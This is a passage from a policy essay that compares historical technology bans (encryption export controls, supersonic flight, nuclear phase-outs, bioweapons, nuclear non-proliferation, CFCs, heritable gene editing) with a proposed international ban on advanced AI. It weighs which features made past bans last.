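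From 1992 the government quickly approved mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take about 12 seconds for 40-bit keys, nine days for 56-bit keys and 10<sup>20</sup> years for 128-bit keys.

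Ordinary customers abroad therefore got weak encryption. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys elsewhere. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted by the foreign version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers. Lotus sold its Notes software abroad with 64-bit keys but gave the NSA a way to read 24 of the bits, so the agency had only 40 left to guess.

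Some of the damage outlasted the rule because websites and browsers went on supporting the old export-grade keys. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many of them into using these keys. About a third of websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable, including American sites that the export rule was never meant to weaken.

The rule also led to absurd distinctions. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a printed book on cryptography but not a disk containing source code from the same book. The following year Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in May 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The appeals court later withdrew that decision so that more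 judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

By then the government had given up most of the controls. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single review.

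Foreign competition and commercial pressure did more than the courts to end the export controls on encryption. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so the controls cost American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from foreigners. Online shops and banks also needed secure connections with customers abroad. The controls had probably delayed the spread of strong encryption in earlier years, when fewer people wanted it and less was available, but by the late 1990s they were failing. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can judge how much the delay was worth.

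### Supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. An aircraft flying that fast trails a cone of shock waves, and everyone the cone passes over hears a boom. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* describes how the agency tested public reaction in Oklahoma City in 1964, with eight booms a day for six months. The share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%, and people filed more than 5,000 claims for broken windows, cracked walls and other damage. The physicist William Shurcliff then led a campaign against the planned American supersonic airliner, and Congress stopped paying for it in 1971.

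The rule limited speed, although people objected to the noise. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that in 1973 researchers could not say how strong a boom was acceptable, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was poor. Speed was easy to check. The agency also recognized that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it let companies apply to test this. It still grants such permits, and the FAA's *Petition for Authorization To Exceed Mach 1* (2026) records one for the aircraft company Hermeus.

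A speed limit also forbids supersonic flights that nobody on the ground would hear. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the colder air above it, which bends shock waves upwards. If an aircraft flies only a little faster than sound, its boom can turn back before reaching the ground. Boom Supersonic's XB-1 demonstrated this in February 2025, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The technique works up to about Mach 1.3, while the British and French airliner Concorde flew at Mach 2.

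How much harm the rule did is unclear. Concorde flew mostly over oceans because of it, but supersonic aircraft also burned a lot of fuel, and only British Airways and Air France ever ran a regular Concorde service of their own. The rule may have affected designers more, because they had no noise target and a test permit does not let an airline carry passengers. The only savings the FAA quantifies are about $2.4 million in permit processing.

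The reversal began in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by December 3 of that year, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The agency did not publish its proposal until July 2, 2026. Under the proposal, an airline could fly at any speed over land if it showed that the boom would raise the air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Popular Science's figure for Concorde works out at about 2 pounds per square foot, 18 times as much.

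The ban was still in force in late October 2026. The FAA had stopped taking comments in August, and National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) predicted that environmental and anti-noise groups would oppose the change. Airlines will also need new rules on noise at take-off and landing, which the agency said in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) it would propose later in the year. The FAA aims to finish both sets of rules by mid-2027. In March, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would make the FAA allow supersonic flights if no boom reaches the ground, but the Senate had not acted on it by July, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026).

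Popular Science objects that the FAA wants to lift the ban before anyone has tested how communities react to the new aircraft. NASA plans such tests with the X-59, an experimental jet shaped to soften the sonic boom. It had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53 by its first anniversary in October, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026), but NASA still had to measure its noise before flying it over selected communities.

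The objection is stronger for aircraft like the X-59 than for those that keep the boom off the ground. A pressure limit also measures annoyance only approximately, because a sudden rise in pressure sounds louder than a gradual one of the same size. A soft thump might exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot and bother hardly anyone. Still, the new limit is much more closely tied to the harm than the old speed limit, which did protect people from civil sonic booms for more than 50 years.

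### Nuclear power in Belgium and Germany

In 2003 Belgium, which got about half its electricity from seven reactors, passed a law to close each one after 40 years and forbid new ones. The Green parties, then in the government, were worried about accidents and radioactive waste. The law allowed the government to intervene if electricity supplies were in danger. It applied only to reactors that produced electricity commercially, so a research reactor at Mol could continue to make radioactive material for medical scans and cancer treatment. This exception was easy to write because a research reactor and a power station are separate buildings with different equipment.

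The law caused trouble even before most of the reactors closed, because successive governments postponed some closures and left the owner, the French company Engie, unsure whether to invest. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, and gas became scarce and expensive. Within weeks the Belgian government decided to keep the two newest reactors running for another ten years, although Engie had been preparing to shut them. In a later deal, the Belgian state took a half share in both reactors and accepted the risk that storing the country's nuclear waste would cost more than the €15 billion Engie agreed to pay.

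In May 2025 the Belgian parliament abandoned the country's nuclear phase-out, voting 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions, to repeal the closure dates and the ban on new reactors. Three of Belgium's seven reactors had already shut, and two more closed later that year because nobody had prepared them to run longer.

Germany completed its exit from nuclear power. A 2002 law would have closed its reactors gradually, but in 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the same government shut eight of the 17 reactors and set closing dates for the others. The ban covered only electricity generation. Like Belgium, Germany exempted research reactors, and it let two factories continue to enrich uranium and make nuclear fuel for other countries.

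The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost in "The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" (2022). They used hourly data from power stations to predict what each would have produced from 2011 to 2017 if the closed reactors had kept running. Coal-fired power stations and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The economists put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from the extra coal shortened people's lives. In their first version, from 2019, they had estimated a cost of about $12 billion and 1,100 extra deaths a year. The size of the revision suggests that the figures are rough.

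Germany burned less coal as it built wind and solar power, as supporters of the nuclear exit point out, but it could have reduced coal faster if it had also kept the reactors. This assumes that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power anyway, which is uncertain because the exit was one of the reasons for building it. The exit reduced nuclear waste and the risk of an accident, but Jarvis and colleagues argue that this risk would have to be far higher than the evidence suggests to justify the exit. Taxpayers also paid the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

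The gas crisis of 2022 delayed the closure of Germany's last nuclear reactors by only three and a half months, to April 15, 2023. The operators had stopped ordering fuel and planned for the staff to leave, and the Greens were in the government. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, has called the nuclear exit a mistake, but the operators are dismantling the reactors, so changing the law would not bring them back soon.

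### The ways bans end

| Restriction | What ended or loosened it | Did it do its job first? |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese gun controls | Foreign rivalry | Probably, with help from a long peace |
| Pause on gene splicing | New safety rules, then evidence that the danger was overstated | Yes |
| Encryption export controls | Foreign rivalry, commercial pressure | For a time, but they were failing by the end |
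| Supersonic ban | A better measure of the harm, commercial pressure (repeal not final) | Yes |
| Belgian nuclear exit | A crisis that changed priorities | Only in part |
| German nuclear exit | Still in force | Yes, at a high cost |

New evidence and better measurements can show that a ban is no longer needed, or that a narrower one would do. Foreign rivalry, commercial pressure and crises make a ban harder to keep whether or not the danger has changed. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, for example, put pressure on Belgium's nuclear phase-out without making its reactors any safer. A government that drops a ban under such pressure may be right to do so, if the ban was too strict or the harm is tolerable, but if dropping a ban on superintelligence turned out to be a mistake, it might not get a chance to correct it.

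Foreign rivalry is probably the greatest threat to a ban on AI. The Tokugawa controls lasted partly because no foreign power seriously threatened Japan for two centuries. The United States and China lack that security, so each would have a reason to leave an agreement as soon as it suspected the other of cheating. The MIRI draft agreement therefore includes both countries and relies heavily on inspection. Tokugawa Japan is otherwise too different from the present to be a useful guide, because its rulers were controlling an old technology that was hardly changing, and they let people keep it.

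The encryption case is most relevant to the draft's restrictions on research, because software and ideas are easy to copy, foreigners can develop their own, and American courts may protect their publication. It is much less relevant to AI chips, which only a few factories can make. The encryption rules also relied on a number that faster computers made obsolete, as better training methods would do to a cap on FLOPs. The encryption limit did more harm to innocent people as computers improved, because 40-bit keys gave customers less protection, whereas a fixed training cap would become too loose, because developers could train more capable models without exceeding it.

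Gene splicing is the most encouraging precedent for a temporary halt. The scientists asked for a narrow pause, met within seven months to replace it and then loosened the rules as they learned more. However, Rowe and Martin could test a bad case safely, with a mouse virus in a sealed laboratory, but nobody knows how to do that with a superintelligence. Tests on weaker systems can help, though only if the results also apply to stronger ones. The biologists also had little money at stake in 1974, two years before Genentech was founded, whereas AI companies have enormous investments to protect.

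A limit on training runs resembles the supersonic ban because both restrict something inspectors can measure in place of a danger nobody can yet measure directly. The FAA stated its reason for limiting speed and allowed test flights that might one day make the limit unnecessary. Drafters of an AI ban could also state what measurement would replace the limit on FLOPs. They could not copy the exception for test flights, because the harm from a test training run might not be as brief or local as a sonic boom.

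The nuclear exits are relevant to whether governments should monitor AI chip factories or dismantle them. Belgium could extend the lives of two reactors because they were still standing, while Germany would have to rebuild. If governments only monitored chip factories, they could quickly lift a ban after learning that AI was safe, or abandon it in a crisis. Dismantling the factories would protect the ban from a sudden change of mind, but if the ban turned out to be a mistake, the losses would continue for years.

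## Prohibitions that lasted

The treaties against biological weapons, nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals all date from before 1990 and are still in force. A newer norm forbids scientists to make gene-edited babies, and nobody has announced a new case since a Chinese experiment caused an outcry in 2018. All four prohibitions let useful related work continue, but some of them failed to stop a lot of the activity they prohibited.

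### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine company may therefore grow anthrax, and an army may study plague to protect its soldiers. The convention itself causes almost no spillover, partly because no international inspector ever visits a laboratory to ask what its germs are for. (The American rules on select agents are domestic law.)

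The lack of inspectors also makes the convention easy to break. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, note that a member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. It joined the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them for Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed. Some former participants said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that mistake and exposed the Soviet programme.

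The members spent six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while learning the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The first objection has some merit, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a cheat can clean it before the inspectors arrive.

Most countries seem to have obeyed the convention anyway. Most governments did not much want biological weapons, because germs are slow, hard to aim, and can infect the army that releases them. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, when it already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Scharre and Lamberth also credit an ancient taboo against poison.

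### Nuclear weapons and enrichment

Nuclear weapons are far more useful to a government, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 offers states something in return for going without them. States that don't have them promise not to acquire them and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In exchange, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament.

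When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began, many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades. Scharre and Lamberth count nine today, and only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty. But those predictions are a poor measure of what would have happened without the treaty, and American protection also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany a reason not to build nuclear weapons.

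The weak point of the bargain is enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the type that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power stations need between 3% and 5%, while bombs typically use about 90%, and the same centrifuges can produce both. Engineers measure the effort in units of separative work. Splitting *F* kilograms of uranium into *P* kilograms of product and *T* kilograms of waste takes

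*P* × V(*p*) + *T* × V(*t*) − *F* × V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)),

and *p*, *t* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the waste and the original uranium. If the waste contains 0.3%, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units. Most of that effort comes early:

| Uranium-235 | Typical use | Share of the work towards 90% already done |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Power stations | 74% |
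| 20% | Some research reactors | 92% |
| 60% | Hardly any civilian use | 98% |
| 90% | Bombs | 100% |

A large power station uses about 20 tonnes of 4% enriched uranium a year, which takes about 105,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) to produce. With about 1,240 more units, the plant that supplies it could turn some of that fuel into 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb. At full capacity this would take under five days, plus the time to rearrange the centrifuges. Inspectors can confirm that such a plant is peaceful today, but neighbouring countries may still worry that it will soon be used to make a bomb.

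In Iran, inspectors tracked the uranium stockpile but had no power to stop it growing. A 2015 agreement limited the country to 3.67% enrichment and a small stockpile, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%. By June 2025, according to the IAEA, it had about 440 kilograms at that level, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants that month.

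The bargain works better elsewhere because most countries with nuclear power buy their fuel instead of enriching uranium themselves. The IAEA keeps a uranium reserve in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers cut them off. An AI agreement could similarly guarantee supervised computing to countries that give up large clusters of their own. But a data centre that runs existing models can switch to training new ones even faster than an enrichment plant can switch to making bomb material. The largest data centres could exceed the MIRI draft's limit within hours.

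### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which originally required them to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments set deadlines for ending production, in 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for developing ones, but people could keep using the refrigerators they already had. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

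The members also allowed exemptions for essential uses, above all asthma inhalers that used CFCs to spray the drug. A use qualified only if it had no acceptable alternative and was either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. Governments had to request a quantity for each year, so exemptions ended unless the members renewed them, and no single country could veto a request. The MIRI draft's medical exceptions lack both clear criteria and protection from a veto.

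Inhalers with a different propellant arrived in the mid-1990s, and the United States ended its exemption for CFC inhalers of albuterol, the most common asthma drug, at the end of 2008. The exemption was carefully timed, but some patients were still worse off when it ended. The new inhalers were under patent, and Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2015 that the average amount insured Americans with asthma paid per albuterol prescription rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban.

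Substitutes also changed the politics. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, resisted controls for years, then supported an international limit in 1986, when it could expect to sell replacements. The Montreal Protocol barred members from buying CFCs from countries outside it, and a fund helped developing countries pay for the switch. Some replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to cut those too.

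Cheating was unusually easy to detect because scientists could find it by sampling the air, without entering factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

### Gene-edited babies

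Heritable genome editing makes changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that future generations can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose CCR5 gene he had tried to edit to protect them from HIV. A third child was born later, and He Jiankui went to prison for three years. The organisers of a summit in Hong Kong said the risks were too great for clinical trials, but that it was time to define a responsible path towards them. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes how leading scientists then called in *Nature* for a moratorium, while supporting laboratory research on embryos and editing to treat existing patients.

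*Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that a 2020 survey of 106 countries found laws or guidelines relevant to heritable genome editing in 96 of them. Of those 96, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none expressly allowed it. In the United States, Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider experiments that would start such a pregnancy, but privately funded researchers may still edit embryos in a dish.

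A ban on implanting edited embryos still allows a great deal of medicine. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* notes that the FDA approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. Doctors in Philadelphia have since treated a baby's rare liver disorder with an editing therapy made only for him. A Japanese law passed in July 2026 will make it a crime to implant edited embryos from July 2027, but it permits supervised basic research and does not apply to ordinary gene therapy, according to the news site UA.News, which cites News-Medical.

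The ten-year moratorium that three gene-therapy organisations proposed in May 2025 would also leave such therapies alone. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) says that heritable editing is unsafe, medically unnecessary and without adequate regulation or ethical agreement. The signatories want stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for unauthorised work, and restricted access to the necessary equipment and materials. Restricting access could also affect fertility clinics and gene-therapy laboratories, which use much of the same equipment. The signatories represent companies that sell the alternative, so they have a commercial reason to protect their field's reputation, though that doesn't make them wrong about the risks.

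They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after reports of companies trying to make such editing acceptable. Smith and Hunt (2026) made the case again in August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that in October two bioethicists called for standards backed by credible international oversight in the medical journal JAMA.

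At least two American companies are now testing the norm. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). In New York, Cathy Tie founded Origin Genomics after her previous company, Manhattan Genomics, closed. Origin Genomics says it focuses solely on research, but NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Tie hopes its data will persuade Congress to let the FDA consider trials. She says the company wants only to prevent disease. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, believes these companies' real business is improving babies.

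Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually screen their embryos and choose a healthy one, which has kept demand for editing low. Screening does not help everyone. NPR met a couple who had only one embryo without an inherited cancer mutation and lost it to a miscarriage. They have since invested in Origin and given it three affected embryos. The low cost of editing may also weaken the norm against it. Undark reports an estimate that editing an embryo would cost a few thousand dollars, while gene therapies often cost millions per patient. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" to countries with looser rules.

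The norm against heritable gene editing has a good record, but violations could go undetected. The world learned of He Jiankui's work because he sought recognition for it. A clinic that wanted only paying customers could keep its work secret, and the edited children would look like any others.

### What the comparative studies found

A list of four prohibitions chosen because they lasted leaves out those that failed. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed both successful and failed attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Of the 44 entries in their summary table, they rate about 25 as successful or generally successful and 12 as failed, short-lived or collapsed. The rest had mixed or unknown results.

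Scharre and Lamberth count a restriction as successful if it restrained what states did. They argue that success depends first on whether states want the restriction, which means weighing the weapon's military value against its horror, and then on whether the restriction is practical. It is more practical when the line is clear, when states can comply and check that others do, and when few countries need to agree. Complete bans, such as "no gas", did better than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. Legal force made little difference, while fear of retaliation mattered more, especially in wartime.

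Scharre and Lamberth's count makes arms control look easier than it is. Their successes include bans on weapons on the Moon and nuclear weapons on the seabed, where few governments wanted to put them. They also include the Tokugawa gun controls, for which they rely on Noel Perrin's discredited account. Their table does not score how clear each ban was or how easy it was to check, so readers cannot use it to test whether those features explain the results. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) also says that clear lines help, but it is not independent support because it cites earlier work by Scharre and by two scholars whose criteria he and Lamberth adapted.

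Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has listed about 160 possible cases of promising technologies that people delayed or abandoned, with or without a treaty, many of which need further study. The examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began also ended without a bomb.

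Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because technologies that nobody built leave few records. A cancelled weapon, for example, may be documented only in an archive. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked, even when its backers stopped for moral or political reasons.

Missing records can also make restraint look more common than it was. Someone assessing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1985 had little firm evidence of the Soviet programme and might have called the treaty a success. Many of Maas's cases may have been ordinary bad investments. Nuclear aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, so their cancellation is weak evidence that governments can stop something profitable.

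In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts looks for cases where somebody could expect a large gain from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. Its researchers collected ideas by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then chose promising ones. They have investigated three: geoengineering, nuclear power, and challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also by AI Impacts, lists CFCs and human genetic engineering as plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

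*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (Rick Korzekwa, AI Impacts, 2023) concludes that social norms can be powerful, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something useful, so they tend to refuse. Limiting a technology's use can also slow its development. From around 1970, for example, regulation and public opposition limited the number of new nuclear plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

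Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone was really tempted to go ahead. For example, a faster COVID-19 vaccine would have saved many lives, but its manufacturer might not have earned much more. The project also studied only cases of restraint, so it cannot show how they differ from cases where people went ahead.

### Does advanced AI have the same features?

The ratings below are rough judgements based on the four prohibitions and the comparative studies.

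| Feature | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Heritable editing | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line | Partly | For bombs, but not for enrichment | Yes | Yes, at pregnancy | Only through stand-ins such as FLOPs |
| Few producers | No | Yes | Fairly few | No | Of chips, but not of ideas |
| Detectable activity | Poorly | Mostly | Yes | Poorly | Large projects only |
| Substitutes | Yes, for nuclear powers | Partly, through alliances | Yes | Usually | For many present uses |
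| Low military or commercial value | Fairly low | No | No | Low so far | No |
| Shared fear | Yes | Yes | Yes, after 1985 | Among most scientists | Not yet |

Unlike "no AI", a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs is a clear line. Scharre and Lamberth, who are concerned with military AI, compare "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late 19th century. They expect bans on particular military uses to work better. They warn that bans on new technologies tend to fail if they depend on technical details, because nobody can predict how the technology will develop. They prefer bans based on intent, like the treaty on blinding lasers. The MIRI draft relies on technical details so that it covers accidents too, which means governments would have to keep adjusting its limit.

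A few companies make AI chips, and the United States and China lead in advanced AI, so an agreement could start with those two governments. The Cold War superpowers signed several arms treaties despite their hostility. But methods for training AI are widely known, and Scharre and Lamberth think falling computing costs could put powerful AI within reach of many more people. The norm against gene-edited babies has held even though many laboratories could break it, but the world could tolerate a violation. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear plants produce about twice the waste of one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. A ban on AI that worked as well as nuclear regulation might therefore still fail.

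Inspectors could find the largest data centres by their size and power use, but they could not tell from outside what the chips are doing. A data centre that trains an AI system may look much like one that updates a search engine. Scharre and Lamberth note that a government could install forbidden software as soon as the inspectors left, so monitoring would have to be continuous. Previous treaties offer limited experience of such verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification rules since the Second World War, but only two major ones in other areas of arms control. One of those two, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, has collapsed.

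Most people could substitute the AI they already have for more advanced AI. Biologists could often use narrow models, much as doctors can use gene therapy instead of embryo editing. AI companies would find the change harder than DuPont did. They could keep selling existing models, but their investors have paid for much better ones. People who hope that superintelligence will cure ageing have no substitute. Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans smarter as a substitute for AI, but this would break another prohibition if it required editing embryos.

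The biggest obstacle to a lasting ban on advanced AI is its military and commercial value, which Scharre and Lamberth consider the most important factor in whether states want a ban. In 1139 the Pope condemned the use of crossbows against Christians, yet within decades European armies were using them widely. Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and made no money in the meantime, whereas AI companies already sell products. *Can a technology really be stopped?* replies that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills everyone. That is true, but weaker systems would still be valuable, and a government might think it could safely build one more.

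Yudkowsky and Soares think the main obstacle is that people do not understand the threat. Supporters of nuclear controls could point to Hiroshima, but BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may not show their dangers so visibly before governments have to act. The ozone hole is a more hopeful precedent, since governments acted on scientific measurements before most people were harmed. But scientists could measure the missing ozone, while experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Even shared fear may not be enough, since people in both superpowers dreaded nuclear war, yet their governments kept building up their arsenals until the 1980s because each also feared falling behind the other.
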